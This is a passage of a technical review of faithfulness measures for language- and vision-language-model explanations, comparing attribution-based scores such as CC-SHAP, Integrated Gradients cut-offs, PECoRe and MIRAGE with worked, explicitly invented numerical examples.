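The cosine itself may also be part of the problem. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compared the attributions for language models' answers to multiple-choice questions with those for their explanations, using five explanations per answer. With a version of Integrated Gradients, one model's cosines on a commonsense dataset averaged 0.014 for the worst of the five explanations and 0.020 for the best. Both would be about 0.51 on Ambsdorf's scale. The Spearman correlations, which compare only how the inputs rank by attribution, were 0.34 and 0.49. There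 can therefore be considerable agreement about which inputs matter most even when the cosine is near zero.

The choice of attribution method also affects which explanation ranks best. When Admoni and colleagues ranked the five explanations with Integrated Gradients and again with LIME, the two methods picked the same best explanation about 20% of the time, which is the rate expected by chance with five candidates.

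### "Snow" and "baseball uniform"

Two VQA-X examples led Ambsdorf to the problem of knowledge-driven words. In the first, the model answers "snowboarding" and mentions snow in its explanation. The heat maps for the answer and the explanation both centre on the snowboarder, with the strongest attribution on the board and almost none on the surrounding scene. Ambsdorf suggests that the model may have learned that snowboards are usually in the snow, and that mentioning snow brought its explanations closer to the human ones in training.

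This explanation received an image score of 0.97 and a text score of 0.99, among the highest in the test set. The scores are high because the answer and explanation rely on the same region. They cannot detect that the explanation mentions something outside that region, because they compare only where the attributions lie, not what the words mean.

In the second example, the model answers "baseball" and explains, "the boy is holding a bat and wearing a baseball uniform." The bat has the strongest attribution for both the answer and the explanation, but the uniform has no significant attribution. The image score is 0.457 (a cosine of −0.09), mainly because some larger areas of the image contribute positively to the answer but negatively to the explanation. Both examples' explanations contain a word that may not depend on the image, but the first has an excellent score and the second a mediocre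 one.

It is uncertain whether the two words came from memory. The heat maps show the sum over the whole explanation, so the attributions for "snow" alone could have differed without the difference being visible. Also, e-UG receives the image as rectangular regions from an object detector. A rectangle around a snowboarder will usually include some of the snow under the board, so an attribution to "the snowboarder" may partly be an attribution to snow.

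### The cut-off in numbers

Wu and Mooney's source identifier, which Ambsdorf calls a "source selector", might separate these words from the others, but it has to be built into a model and trained. As a simpler alternative, he suggests adding up each token's attributions and leaving the token out of the score if the total falls below a threshold. This would work with any model that already has token attributions.

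An invented version of the tennis example shows when the cut-off would help. Suppose the answer "tennis" has attributions of 0.1 for the woman, 0.9 for the racket and 0.1 for the net. The explanation contains three function words and one content word.

| Word | Woman | Racket | Net | Signed total | Total of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.03 | −0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| "is" | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
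| "a" | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| "racket" | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The function words' attributions add up to (0.05, −0.05, 0.06). Adding "racket" brings the explanation's total to (0.06, 0.03, 0.06), which has a cosine of 0.48 with the answer. A cut-off of 0.05 removes the three function words and leaves only "racket", with attributions of (0.01, 0.08, 0) and a cosine of 0.99. The cut-off therefore raises the explanation's rescaled image score from 0.74 to almost 1, although the stated reason is the same.

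Now suppose the attributions for "racket" are ten times as large, (0.1, 0.8, 0). The cosine is 0.996 with the function words and 0.994 without them. The cut-off barely changes the cosine because the content word already dominates the sum.

Filtering therefore matters only when the function words' combined attributions are about as large as those of the content words. Under the noise explanation, this is the case for the images in e-SNLI-VE, so the cut-off could also help decide between Ambsdorf's two explanations. If the image scores moved well away from 0.5 once the weak tokens were removed, noise would be the likelier cause. If they stayed near 0.5, the model's answer and its explanation probably rely on different parts of the image.

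The threshold is hardest to set in the cases that need it most. With the weak version of "racket", any value between 0.03 and 0.09 works, but 0.10 removes every word and leaves no score. With the strong version, any value between 0.03 and 0.9 works. Researchers would also have to decide what to do with explanations that lose all their words. Leaving them out of the average would raise a model's score by ignoring the explanations that made least use of the image.

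### Positive and negative attributions can cancel

Suppose the explanation also contains "woman", with attributions of (0.40, −0.35, −0.03). The woman in the picture makes the word much more likely and the racket makes it much less likely, but the signed total is 0.02. The cut-off would drop "woman" along with "the", although the image strongly influenced "woman".

Negative totals cause a related problem. Taken literally, a rule that drops every total below a positive threshold would also drop a token with a total of −0.9. In the e-UG variant without the additional question, the image attributions for VQA-X explanations were mostly strongly negative, so a literal cut-off would remove many of the tokens that the image affected most. Using the absolute value of the total would solve this problem, but not the cancellation.

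Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, faced the same choice when they measured how much each segment of a model's written reasoning contributed to its final answer. They found that opening segments often had negative totals although they set up the problem, and concluded that negative attributions should not count as unimportant. They therefore used two numbers. Strength is the sum of the absolute attributions, adjusted for the segment's length. Consistency measures cancellation:

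consistency = |sum of attributions| / sum of absolute attributions.

It is 1 when all attributions have the same sign and close to 0 when they cancel almost completely.

Using absolute totals alone would not fix the cut-off. In the table, "the", "a" and "racket" all have an absolute total of 0.09, so no threshold on that number can separate "racket" from the two function words. The absolute total of 0.78 keeps "woman" from being treated as noise, but the signed total is needed to distinguish "racket" from "the" and "a".

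Using both numbers works better than using either alone, and a rule that kept any word with a high value on at least one would sort this example correctly. "Woman" has a high absolute total and "racket" has a consistency of 1, while the function words have low absolute totals and consistencies no higher than 0.5. The rule would work less well on real noise, since a function word whose small attributions happened to share a sign would also have a consistency of 1.

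### What the signed total measures

Despite these problems, the signed total has a useful meaning. It follows from the property of Integrated Gradients that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′).

Here IGᵢ is the attribution to input i. If F is the probability of a token, x the real input and x′ a blank one, the attributions add up to the amount by which the real input raises that probability. A cut-off on this total therefore resembles comparing the token's probability with and without the input, so it could work for function words, whose probability hardly changes with the photograph.

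The resemblance is closest when the total covers every input. Ambsdorf describes his proposal in two ways, once with a token's total attribution and once with its total for one modality, the image or the text. The first version is a poor filter for the image score. In the sentence about the horse, "omelet" would probably have a high total because of the hypothesis, so its image attributions would stay in the score even if they were pure noise.

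The second version avoids this, but the total for one modality is only part of the change. Some of the rest is attributed to the words the model has already written, which Ambsdorf leaves out. Suppose the probability of "racket" rises from almost 0 on a blank input to 0.90. If 0.70 of that 0.90 is attributed to "is holding a", the image, the question and the answer share only 0.20.

A modality's total can be zero even when the model needs that modality to produce its output. In the earlier example from Sundararajan and colleagues, a function returns the smaller of two numbers, and Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first when the input is (1, 3). If the second number stands for the image, the image's attribution is zero, but setting that number to zero reduces the output from 1 to 0. A cut-off would therefore discard a word that the model could not have produced without the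 image.

This problem extends beyond one function. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that are both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. They proved that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, a zero attribution does not generally mean that the output is insensitive to that input. Without further assumptions, these attributions may predict how the output would respond to changes in the input no better than guessing. They also found that running the model many times can work better once the question is precise.

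The cut-off should depend on whether the image changes the probability of a word. To test this, one can run the model with the image and again with a blank in its place, keeping the question and the preceding words fixed. If Integrated Gradients also goes from the blank to the image with the text fixed, the image attributions add up to exactly the difference in probability between the two runs. In the first tennis example, that would be 0.02 for "The", 0.60 for "woman" and 0.10 for "racket". The cut-off therefore doesn't require attributions, only two runs of the model per token. By contrast, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300 gradient steps to approximate the attributions to within 5%. Even an error of that size can matter when large attributions nearly cancel. For "woman", with attributions of 0.40 and −0.35, the error could be as large as the total of 0.02.

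*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) argues that Integrated Gradients performs poorly for large language models because part of the path from the blank input to the real one is unlike anything in the model's training data. This affects how the method divides the credit, but not the overall total, which depends only on the two ends of the path. However, the blank input at one end may also be unlike any training example, and every cut-off of this kind depends on it. The two-run version also shares the weakness of with-and-without comparisons. For instance, a cut-off of 0.15 would drop the easily guessed "racket".

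### Why dropping "snow" would be a mistake

Even a cut-off that measured dependence perfectly would treat "the" and "snow" alike. If "snow" came from memory, its total would be low and the filter would remove it. The snowboarding explanation would then keep its score of 0.97 or score higher, because the word that made it suspect would no longer count. In general, the more details a model added from habit, the more of them the filter would leave out of the score.

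Function words and knowledge-driven content words therefore need different treatment. Removing "the" loses no information about the photograph, whereas "snow" tells the reader what the photograph shows and perhaps why the model answered as it did. A content word's falling below the cut-off is itself a finding, which researchers could report separately, for example as the share of content words that do not appear to depend on the image.

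A list of function words would be a safer way to filter out articles and auxiliary verbs than a cut-off, although it would also remove "near", which can describe the scene. Admoni and colleagues use a list to exclude punctuation and formatting marks, but only from the input that receives the attributions, so every token of the explanation still counts towards their score.

Content words below the cut-off are not all suspect either. The explanation about the Guns N' Roses T-shirt needs the words "classic rock", but they may have a low image total for the same reason as "snow". Whether a word with a low total is suspect depends on what the sentence claims. A total of attributions cannot distinguish "There is snow on the ground", which presents snow as visible evidence, from "snowboards are used on snow", which states a general fact.

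One can test a suspect word instead of dropping it. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, treat an explanation as a hypothesis about the model. Their program extracts the visual concepts the explanation mentions, edits the image to change them, and runs the model again. A language model then helps assess how the answer and the explanation changed. On 120 questions, the procedure found substantial gaps between the evidence that several vision-language models cited and the evidence that affected their answers.

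For the snowboarding photograph, the program might replace the snow with sand and leave the rider and board unchanged. If the model still mentioned snow, the word would not depend on the snow in the picture. If it stopped mentioning snow but still answered "snowboarding", the word would depend on the image, but the snow would not be necessary for the answer.

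## A consistency measure that weighs every word equally

Ambsdorf's score adds up the attributions of an explanation's words, so a word that the input strongly affected counts for more than one it hardly affected. CC-SHAP, the measure that Parcalabescu and Frank proposed for language models in 2023, instead rescales every word's attributions to the same total before combining them, so "the" can influence the score as much as "racket". *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), a study of models compressed by storing their weights less precisely, still lists CC-SHAP among its faithfulness metrics.

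### From Shapley values to a score

The calculation starts from φⱼᵗ, the Shapley value of input token j for generated token t. Exact values would require a run of the model on every subset of the input, or about 10¹⁵ subsets for 50 tokens. Parcalabescu and Frank sample 2p + 1 subsets for p tokens, which makes 101 in this case. They then compute

rⱼᵗ = φⱼᵗ / Σᵢ |φᵢᵗ|,

cⱼ = (1/T) · Σₜ rⱼᵗ,

CC-SHAP = 1 − D(C(P), C(E)).

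The contribution ratio rⱼᵗ is input token j's share of everything the input contributed to generated token t, with its sign kept. For each generated token, the absolute values of these ratios add up to 1. cⱼ is the average of input token j's ratios over all T tokens of an output. C(P) lists these averages for the answer, and C(E) lists them for the explanation. The divergence D is the cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine, so CC-SHAP is the cosine between the two lists, without Ambsdorf's rescaling to a range from 0 to 1.

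### An article with half the vote

Take an invented explanation of two words, a content word and an article, generated from an input of two words.

| | First input word | Second input word | Share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content word | 0.60 | 0.05 | 92% |
| Article | 0.001 | 0.004 | 20% |
| Sum of both | 0.601 | 0.054 | 92% |
| Average of their ratios | 0.56 | 0.44 | 56% |

The article has almost no effect on the sum. In the average, its ratios of 0.2 and 0.8 count as much as the content word's 0.92 and 0.08, although the input contributed 130 times as much to the content word. If the answer's contributions are (0.50, 0.05), summing gives a cosine of almost exactly 1, while averaging gives 0.85. With three such articles instead of one, the cosine from averaging falls to 0.61, and the cosine from summing remains almost exactly 1.

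The problem may be smaller in practice than a two-word input suggests. If an article's contributions were spread evenly over 50 input tokens, each ratio would have a magnitude of only 0.02 and would hardly affect the cosine, which depends mostly on the largest entries. Random contributions also partly cancel across a long explanation. The problem is worst when many function words draw on the same few input tokens, because their ratios then add up. Parcalabescu and Frank do not report ratios for function words separately, so it is unclear which case is typical.

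### Why normalise at all?

Parcalabescu and Frank normalise to make the answer's contributions comparable with the explanation's. Shapley values depend on how probable the output is, what the model would predict without the input, and any extra prompt text that asks for the explanation, all of which can differ between an answer and its explanation.

However, this reason does not require normalising each word. The cosine ignores overall size, so Ambsdorf could compare summed attributions directly, and the same would work for summed Shapley values. The article would then keep its small weight.

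Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) give a better argument for normalising in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, which extends the measure to models that also process images. They normalise to make the generated tokens comparable with one another. Suppose the tennis photograph raises the probability of "umpire" from 0.001 to 0.05. The word becomes fifty times as likely, but its contributions add up to only 0.049, against 0.60 for "woman" in the first tennis example, so a plain sum would count "woman" twelve times as much. Normalising corrects this, but it gives the same boost to an article, such as "the", whose contributions are small because the photograph was irrelevant to it.

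In an appendix to their 2023 paper, Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge that enough explanation tokens with very small contributions "might ruin the aggregation" once normalisation has enlarged them. They added a check for such tokens, a kind of cut-off, but describe the cases as extremely rare and give no threshold. In the 2024 paper, they defend averaging by arguing that all tokens should be equally important, which is hard to justify for articles such as "the". They concede that they cannot certify averaging as better than the alternatives.

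### Low scores for text models

Parcalabescu and Frank tested eleven open models on five tasks, with 100 examples each. e-SNLI is the same task as e-SNLI-VE, but with a sentence in place of the picture. DisambigQA asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and ComVE asks which of two sentences goes against common sense. The table gives the average CC-SHAP for explanations written after the answer. In each cell, the first number is for the base model and the second is for its chat version, which was trained further to follow instructions.

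| Model | e-SNLI | disambigQA | ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | −0.11 / 0.13 | −0.05 / 0.10 | −0.04 / −0.03 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | −0.08 / 0.15 | −0.03 / 0.25 | −0.04 / 0.02 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.08 / 0.18 | −0.19 / 0.13 | −0.09 / 0.11 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.07 / 0.16 | −0.09 / 0.08 | 0.02 / 0.12 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.10 / 0.01 | 0.20 / 0.24 | 0.11 / 0.10 |

The chat versions of LLaMA 2 and Mistral score higher than their base models on all three tasks, while Falcon 40B shows no clear pattern. Parcalabescu and Frank found no relation between a model's size and its score. The highest value in the table is only 0.25. Such low scores may mean that the models explain their answers with different evidence from what they used, but function words could also have pulled the scores towards zero. Function words could also affect the gap between base and chat models, since chat training changes how a model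 phrases its explanations. Recomputing the scores with sums instead of averages would help to settle this.

Over three repeated runs on ComVE, CC-SHAP varied much less than tests that edit the input. Parcalabescu and Frank count this as a strength and explain that the input contributions stay almost the same even when the model words its explanation differently. But a measure that gives little weight to the words that changed should also vary little. If one explanation cites the racket and the next cites the net, most of their other words may be identical.

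Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested whether CC-SHAP can identify a faithful explanation. They put false facts into a model's prompt, for example that Rihanna is a researcher in one version and a lawyer in the other. When asked whether she is a singer, the model should answer "no" in both versions, but for different reasons. They then wrote an explanation to match each version and counted how often a measure scored the matching explanation higher, which would happen half the time by chance.

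For explanations given after the answer, CC-SHAP succeeded in 47% to 56% of cases on three of the four tasks, across two models. On the fourth task, capital-city analogies, it succeeded in 35% of cases with one model and 90% with the other. Neither figure is very informative, because the false facts often did not take effect on that task. CC-SHAP did better than two rival tests, but those give yes-or-no results, so they often score both explanations the same, which counts as a failure.

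Equal weighting may partly explain these results. One of the explanations reads "Joe Biden is a researcher, not the president of the United States". Only "researcher" identifies the false fact, and it is one of twelve equally weighted words. Zaman and Srivastava did not test this possibility, and their results could just as well reflect a weakness in Shapley values or in the cosine.

### How much explanations draw on the image

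For models that process images, Parcalabescu and Frank also calculate how far an output relied on text. They add up the absolute averages |cⱼ| for the text tokens and divide by the total for text and image together:

text share = Σ_text |cⱼ| / (Σ_text |cⱼ| + Σ_image |cⱼ|).

The rest is the image share. To avoid favouring either side, they cut the image into about as many patches as there are text tokens. They applied both measures to four models with 7 billion parameters each. The table shows the results for 100 questions from VQA, again with explanations written after the answer. The last column gives the average CC-SHAP on VALSE, a set of tests in which the model had to choose the correct caption from two.

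| Model | Text share, answer | Text share, explanation | CC-SHAP, VQA | CC-SHAP, VALSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87% | 63% | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97% | 69% | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89% | 84% | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85% | 83% | 0.43 | 0.12 |

The image may still have been necessary despite a text share of 85%. mPLUG-Owl3 answered 86% of these questions correctly, which would be difficult without the image. Words in the question receive large contributions because they specify what the model has to answer.

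In all four models, the image share is higher for explanations than for answers. Parcalabescu and Frank interpret this as an inconsistency, because the models rely little on the image when answering but use it more when justifying the answer they have already given. They rule out the greater length of explanations as the cause, because text and image are divided into similar numbers of parts. This division balances the input, but the measure still weighs every generated word equally.

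In the earlier example, suppose the first input is the text and the second is the image. The content word then has a text share of 92%, but averaging it with an article that hardly used either input lowers the share to 56%. An explanation can therefore appear to rely heavily on the image even when none of its words do.

In one example, BakLLaVA answers a question about where a horse is with "On sidewalk". The image share is 10% for this answer and 36% for the explanation, which begins, "A man is riding a horse on a city street near an intersection." Seven of these thirteen words are articles, prepositions or an auxiliary verb, so they carry more than half the weight in the sentence. The image share may well have risen because the model was describing the scene, but checking this would require separate shares for words like "horse" and words like "an".

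### Scoring the whole explanation at once

Admoni and colleagues avoid the equal vote by attributing the explanation as a single output. For an input x and a generated text y, they use the sequence log-probability,

SLP(x, y) = Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

and calculate how much each input token contributed to this one number. They do not rescale individual words, so a word carries weight according to how much the input changed its log-probability.

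This handles function words better than averaging does. In the first tennis example, the photograph raised the log-probability of "The" by 0.03, of "woman" by 1.39 and of "racket" by 0.12. "The" accounts for about 2% of the total, whereas CC-SHAP would give it a third of the weight. Using logarithms also makes "umpire" count for more, since its rise in probability from 0.001 to 0.05 adds 3.9. But one very surprising word can now outweigh the rest of the sentence, and individual attributions for "The" may still be large if they cancel each other out.

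Admoni and colleagues used this method to score about 428,000 explanations for 85,000 answers to multiple-choice questions. The scores barely differed between correct and wrong answers. For LLaMA-3.1-8B on the commonsense dataset ECQA, the average Spearman correlation between the answer's LIME attributions and the explanation's was 0.186 for correct answers and 0.182 for wrong ones.

They then trained the model on pairs of explanations, marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The average correlation on ECQA rose from 0.182 to 0.206, while accuracy fell only from 70.3% to 69.7%. Training on the preferred explanations alone lowered the correlation to 0.107. The gains largely disappeared under a different attribution method. A model trained with Integrated Gradients, for instance, scored 0.177 with LIME both before and after training. The training therefore seems to improve agreement as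 one method defines it, which is a weaker result than making explanations more faithful in general. Admoni and colleagues do not break the gains down by type of word, so the gains may come partly from changes in phrasing.

### What the skip list removes

Admoni and colleagues exclude a list of "skip tokens" to reduce noise, but the list covers only the input, so it does not remove function words from the explanation. In a grid of attributions with a row for each explanation word and a column for each input word, the list deletes columns, which changes which parts of the input can receive credit. Every row still counts, including the rows for articles.

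LIME keeps the skipped tokens fixed while it varies the rest of the input, and the comparison between the two sets of attributions leaves them out. According to an appendix, the list of skipped tokens applies to "both the decision and explanation inputs". The explanation input is the prompt that asks for an explanation, made up of the question, the options and the chosen answer, so the list does not cover the generated explanation. The sequence log-probability sums over every generated token. This matches Captum's *Utilities*, the documentation of the attribution library that Admoni and colleagues used, according to which the setting for skipped tokens removes them from the representation of the input.

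Even on the input side, the list removes only markers that begin the text, enclose the speaker's label or end a turn, plus a few formatting marks. Admoni and colleagues give punctuation as an example of what the list removes in the main text, but their appendix says they kept ordinary punctuation and stop words (very common words such as "the") in the main experiments because these may reflect how the model reasons.

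To exclude the explanation's function words, one could leave their log-probabilities out of the sum but keep the words in the text, so that the model still predicts each later word from the complete sentence. With LIME, this exclusion has to happen before the calculation, because Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes* documentation states that LIME returns attributions only for the output as a whole. CC-SHAP makes it easier because it computes separate values for every generated token. If those values were stored, one could drop the articles, or replace the average with a sum, and recalculate the scores without running the model again.

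## Comparing predictions with and without the source text

Ambsdorf's score and CC-SHAP attribute every generated word, including the many that depend little on the input. PECoRe first finds the words whose predictions change when the source text is removed, and then attributes only those. Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) developed it for translation in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, where the source text, or context, is the text before the current sentence. MIRAGE adapts the method to answers based on retrieved documents. Neither is specific to explanations, but both work on any text that a model generates from a source. Researchers have also applied the same comparison to images.

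In earlier studies, researchers usually chose the word to examine in advance. For "The pictures of the cat ___", they would pick the verb "are" and check whether its attribution fell on "pictures". This tests only words for which the researcher already expects a certain result. Sarti and colleagues therefore treat finding the context-sensitive words as a separate task.

### From "ils" to "elles"

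French has two words for "they": "elles" for an all-female group or feminine nouns, and "ils" otherwise. In an example from Sarti and colleagues, a model translates a question about whether some people are at the hotel. With the preceding text it writes "Sont-elles à l'hôtel?", and without it "Ils sont à l'hôtel?". PECoRe finds the reason for "elles" in five steps:

1. The model translates the sentence with the context.
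2. The program runs the model again without the context, but makes it follow the first translation word by word. At each position, the model receives the words of that translation so far and computes probabilities for the next one.
3. The program calculates the KL divergence between the two predictions at each position.
4. A cut-off selects the tokens with high scores as context-sensitive.
5. For each selected token, an attribution method scores the words of the context, and a second cut-off keeps the most influential ones.

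The second step is necessary because the two translations don't line up. Left to itself, the model without context begins with "Ils", so there would be no matching position at which to compare "elles". After the forced beginning "Sont-", its next choice is "ils", and the comparison concerns the pronoun alone. With invented probabilities, the scores might look like this:

| Token | Prediction with the context | Prediction without it | KL divergence |
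|---|---|---|---|
| "elles" | elles 0.85, ils 0.12, others 0.03 | elles 0.15, ils 0.80, others 0.05 | 1.23 |
| "hôtel" | hôtel 0.97, others 0.03 | hôtel 0.96, others 0.04 | 0.001 |

Only "elles" goes on to the fifth step, contrastive attribution. An ordinary attribution for "elles" would mix the reasons for choosing a pronoun with the reasons for choosing a feminine one. Contrastive attribution explains why the model preferred "elles" to "ils", for instance by attributing the difference between their probabilities. Anything that affects both probabilities equally cancels out. If the preceding sentence were about two sisters, "sisters" should receive a high score, and PECoRe would then return the pair "sisters" and "elles".

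Forcing the same words in both runs can hide the context's indirect influence. In one translation that Sarti and colleagues examined, the context led a model to translate "goods" as the masculine "biens" instead of the feminine "marchandises", so the translation of "taxed" also changed, from "taxées" to "taxés". PECoRe selected "biens" but not "taxés". The context influenced "taxés" only through "biens", and the run without context already contained "biens", so it could predict the masculine ending too. In an explanation, the first word taken from a document could likewise make the words after it seem independent of the document.

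### Function words that need the context

"Elles" is a function word, so filtering with a list of function words would have removed the one word in the sentence that clearly depends on the context. Articles can also depend on context. In another translation, the model rendered "in the archipelagos" with the singular "l'archipel" when it had no context. When it had the preceding text, which used the plural "les archipels", it wrote the plural, and PECoRe selected the article "les" as context-sensitive.

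When the answer is a fact from a document, content words tend to score highest. *Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a related comparison that removes one sentence of the source at a time. In the answer "A mosquito has two wings", "two" scored highest. For a question about who founded a shipbuilding company, pieces of the founders' names scored highest. These are only two examples, but they are consistent with a measure that separates words based on the source from words based on the model's own knowledge.

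### Which measure finds the right words?

Sarti and colleagues compared ways of scoring context sensitivity on 250 English–French examples from film dialogue and 400 handcrafted ones. Human annotators had marked the words whose translation depends on context and the context words that resolve the ambiguity. In some examples, the context determines how to translate a pronoun, and in others it determines the choice of a word. For example, the "bow" in "Hand me that bow" should be translated as "arc" after a sentence about shooting and as "ruban" after a sentence about wrapping a present.

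The models were trained to use preceding sentences but often did not need them. The table shows the results for OpusMT Large, one of the larger models.

| Examples | Correct with the context | Correct only with the context |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns in film dialogue | 83% | 58% |
| Pronouns, handcrafted | 68% | 31% |
| Word choice, handcrafted | 38% | 10% |

In a quarter of the film dialogue examples, the model chose the right pronoun both with and without the context. Sarti and colleagues attribute such cases to biases, such as a preference for masculine pronouns. The annotators still marked these pronouns as context-sensitive, because a human translator would need the context. A measure that correctly found no dependence on the context would be scored as wrong. The fairest test therefore uses only the examples that the model got right with the context and wrong without it.

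The comparison covered four measures. Two use only the chosen word's probability with the context, p, and its probability without the context, q. The likelihood ratio is p / (p + q), and pointwise contextual cross-mutual information (P-CXMI) uses the logarithm of p / q. Both depend only on p / q, so they give the same information about each word and can differ only in which words pass a cut-off. The third measure, KL divergence, covers the whole vocabulary. The fourth, context saliency, adds up the sizes of the gradients for the context words and divides by the total for the whole input.

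Each measure selected the words that scored at least one standard deviation above the sentence's mean. The two measures of the chosen word matched the annotations well on the examples that needed the context, but did worse on the full sets, particularly for word choice. KL divergence matched or beat those two measures, and context saliency performed poorly. Sarti and colleagues conclude that the context's total share of the attribution does not reliably predict whether a word depends on the context.

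That result supports running the model twice rather than inferring dependence from a sum of gradients. It is relevant to Ambsdorf's proposed cut-off, which also adds up a token's attributions to one part of the input. But it does not test the cut-off directly, because gradient sizes, unlike Integrated Gradients attributions, do not add up to a change in probability.

Some of the selected words that appeared to be errors were correct. Several were forms of "you", which is "vous" in formal French and "toi" or "tu" in informal French. The models had matched the level of formality in the preceding text, but the annotators had marked only gendered pronouns. Sarti and colleagues therefore regard their scores as a lower bound.

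They also tested the fifth step on its own, starting from the words that the annotators had marked. The two gradient methods, which contrast the predictions with and without context, were the most robust, although their success varied widely between examples. Scores fell when the step started from words that PECoRe had selected instead. Scores fell most for the method that used the weights of a single attention head, chosen because it had matched the annotations best. A head that tracks gendered pronouns may be little use for other kinds of context.

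### From sensitive words to cited documents

A document-based question-answering system retrieves documents, adds them to the prompt and has a language model write an answer. Developers can ask the model to cite the documents, but it may not comply. In *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) prompted two 7-billion-parameter models for citations, but 54.5% of one model's sentences and 62.4% of the other's had none. Their alternative, MIRAGE, derives citations from the model's predictions.

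MIRAGE scores each answer token by the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the documents, and selects the tokens above a cut-off. For a selected token y, the program also finds the token y′ that the model would have chosen at that position without the documents. The score of document token j is

aⱼ = ‖∇ⱼ [p(y) − p(y′)]‖,

where the model computes both probabilities with the documents present, and ∇ⱼ is the gradient with respect to the vector that represents token j. In one example, the model writes "smaller" where it would have written "PC" without the documents, and the word "few" in the first document receives a high score. MIRAGE keeps either the three highest-scoring document tokens or the top 5%. It then cites every document that contains one of them.

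Because aⱼ is the length of a vector, positive and negative values cannot cancel as they do in Ambsdorf's totals, but the score also doesn't show whether a document token made "smaller" more or less likely. When y and y′ are the same token, the two terms in the formula are identical and every document token scores zero. This can happen even when the KL divergence is high. For example, the documents might raise the probability of "1918" from 0.40 to 0.95, although the model would have written "1918" without them. PECoRe's versions avoid these zero scores because they take the second prediction from the run without context.

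Selecting tokens first also saves computation. Scoring the whole answer takes two forward runs of the model, while attribution takes a backward run for each selected token. If 20 of an answer's 200 tokens pass the cut-off, attribution needs 20 backward runs instead of 200.

### A calibrated cut-off and a relative one

Qi and colleagues tested two ways of setting the first cut-off. The calibrated cut-off is the fixed number that gives the best agreement with human labels on 142 examples. The relative cut-off, which needs no labels, is the mean of the answer's own scores plus one standard deviation, the same rule Sarti and colleagues used to compare measures.

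Suppose the five tokens of an answer have scores of 0.02, 0.01, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.90. Their mean is 0.198 and their standard deviation is 0.351, which add up to a relative cut-off of about 0.55. Only the last token is above it. The table compares this rule with a fixed cut-off of 0.10 on four invented answers.

| Scores | Relative cut-off | Passes the relative cut-off | Passes a fixed cut-off of 0.10 |
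|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.01, 0.05, 0.01, 0.90 | 0.55 | last token | last token |
| the same scores divided by 100 | 0.0055 | last token | none |
| 0.90, 0.85, 0.95, 0.90, 0.02 | 1.08 | none | first four tokens |
| 0.02, 0.01, 9.00, 0.01, 0.90 | 5.51 | third token | third and last tokens |

Dividing every score by 100 also divides the mean and the standard deviation by 100, so the relative rule selects the same token. This still leads to a citation, even though the documents hardly affected any prediction in the second answer. The rule therefore cannot be used to detect that an answer barely used its source.

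The third answer shows the opposite failure. Four of its five tokens depend strongly on the documents, but the high mean pushes the cut-off above all of them. No more than half of an answer's tokens can lie at least one standard deviation above the mean, however much the answer depends on its source. Sarti and colleagues used two standard deviations to find the most striking cases in unlabelled translations, which lowers the limit to a fifth. The cut-off for the first answer would then be 0.901, so even its token at 0.90 would narrowly fail.

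In the fourth answer, one extreme score makes another high score hard to see. Scores can be this extreme because KL divergence has no upper limit. It becomes very large when a token has a high probability with the source but almost none without it. Li and colleagues therefore prefer the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and takes the mean of the results. It is symmetric and never exceeds 1 bit per token.

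Li and colleagues also propose an absolute check. If no source sentence scores above 0.02 bits, roughly the level of noise, the system should report that it found little evidence that the model used the source, instead of citing the highest-scoring sentence. This would catch the second answer in the table. But a sentence's score sums over all tokens of the answer, so a long answer could exceed 0.02 bits through noise alone. A low score is also ambiguous. If two sentences state the same fact, removing either one changes little, and removal-based scores also fall when the model has already learned the fact, as Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) found in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*.

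A calibrated cut-off can select nothing or nearly everything when that is correct. However, it needs labelled examples, and a value fitted to one model may not suit another whose predictions are generally more confident. MIRAGE's labels mark what people consider supported, so calibration finds the level of dependence that best predicts those judgements.

### Agreement with human labels

Qi and colleagues tested MIRAGE on XOR-AttriQA, a set of factual questions with short answers in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu. Annotators had labelled whether each retrieved document supported the answer. MIRAGE has to analyse the run that produced the answer, so the researchers kept only the 1,144 of 4,720 test examples for which the original model generated the same answer again.

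MIRAGE was compared with TRUE, an entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another. TRUE has 11 billion parameters and was trained mainly on English.

| Method | Average agreement with annotators |
|---|---|
| TRUE, original languages | 68.0% |
| TRUE, after translation into English | 84.2% |
| MIRAGE, relative cut-off, top 3 document tokens | 79.0% |
| MIRAGE, relative cut-off, top 5% | 83.4% |
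| MIRAGE, calibrated cut-off, top 3 | 84.8% |
| MIRAGE, calibrated cut-off, top 5% | 86.7% |

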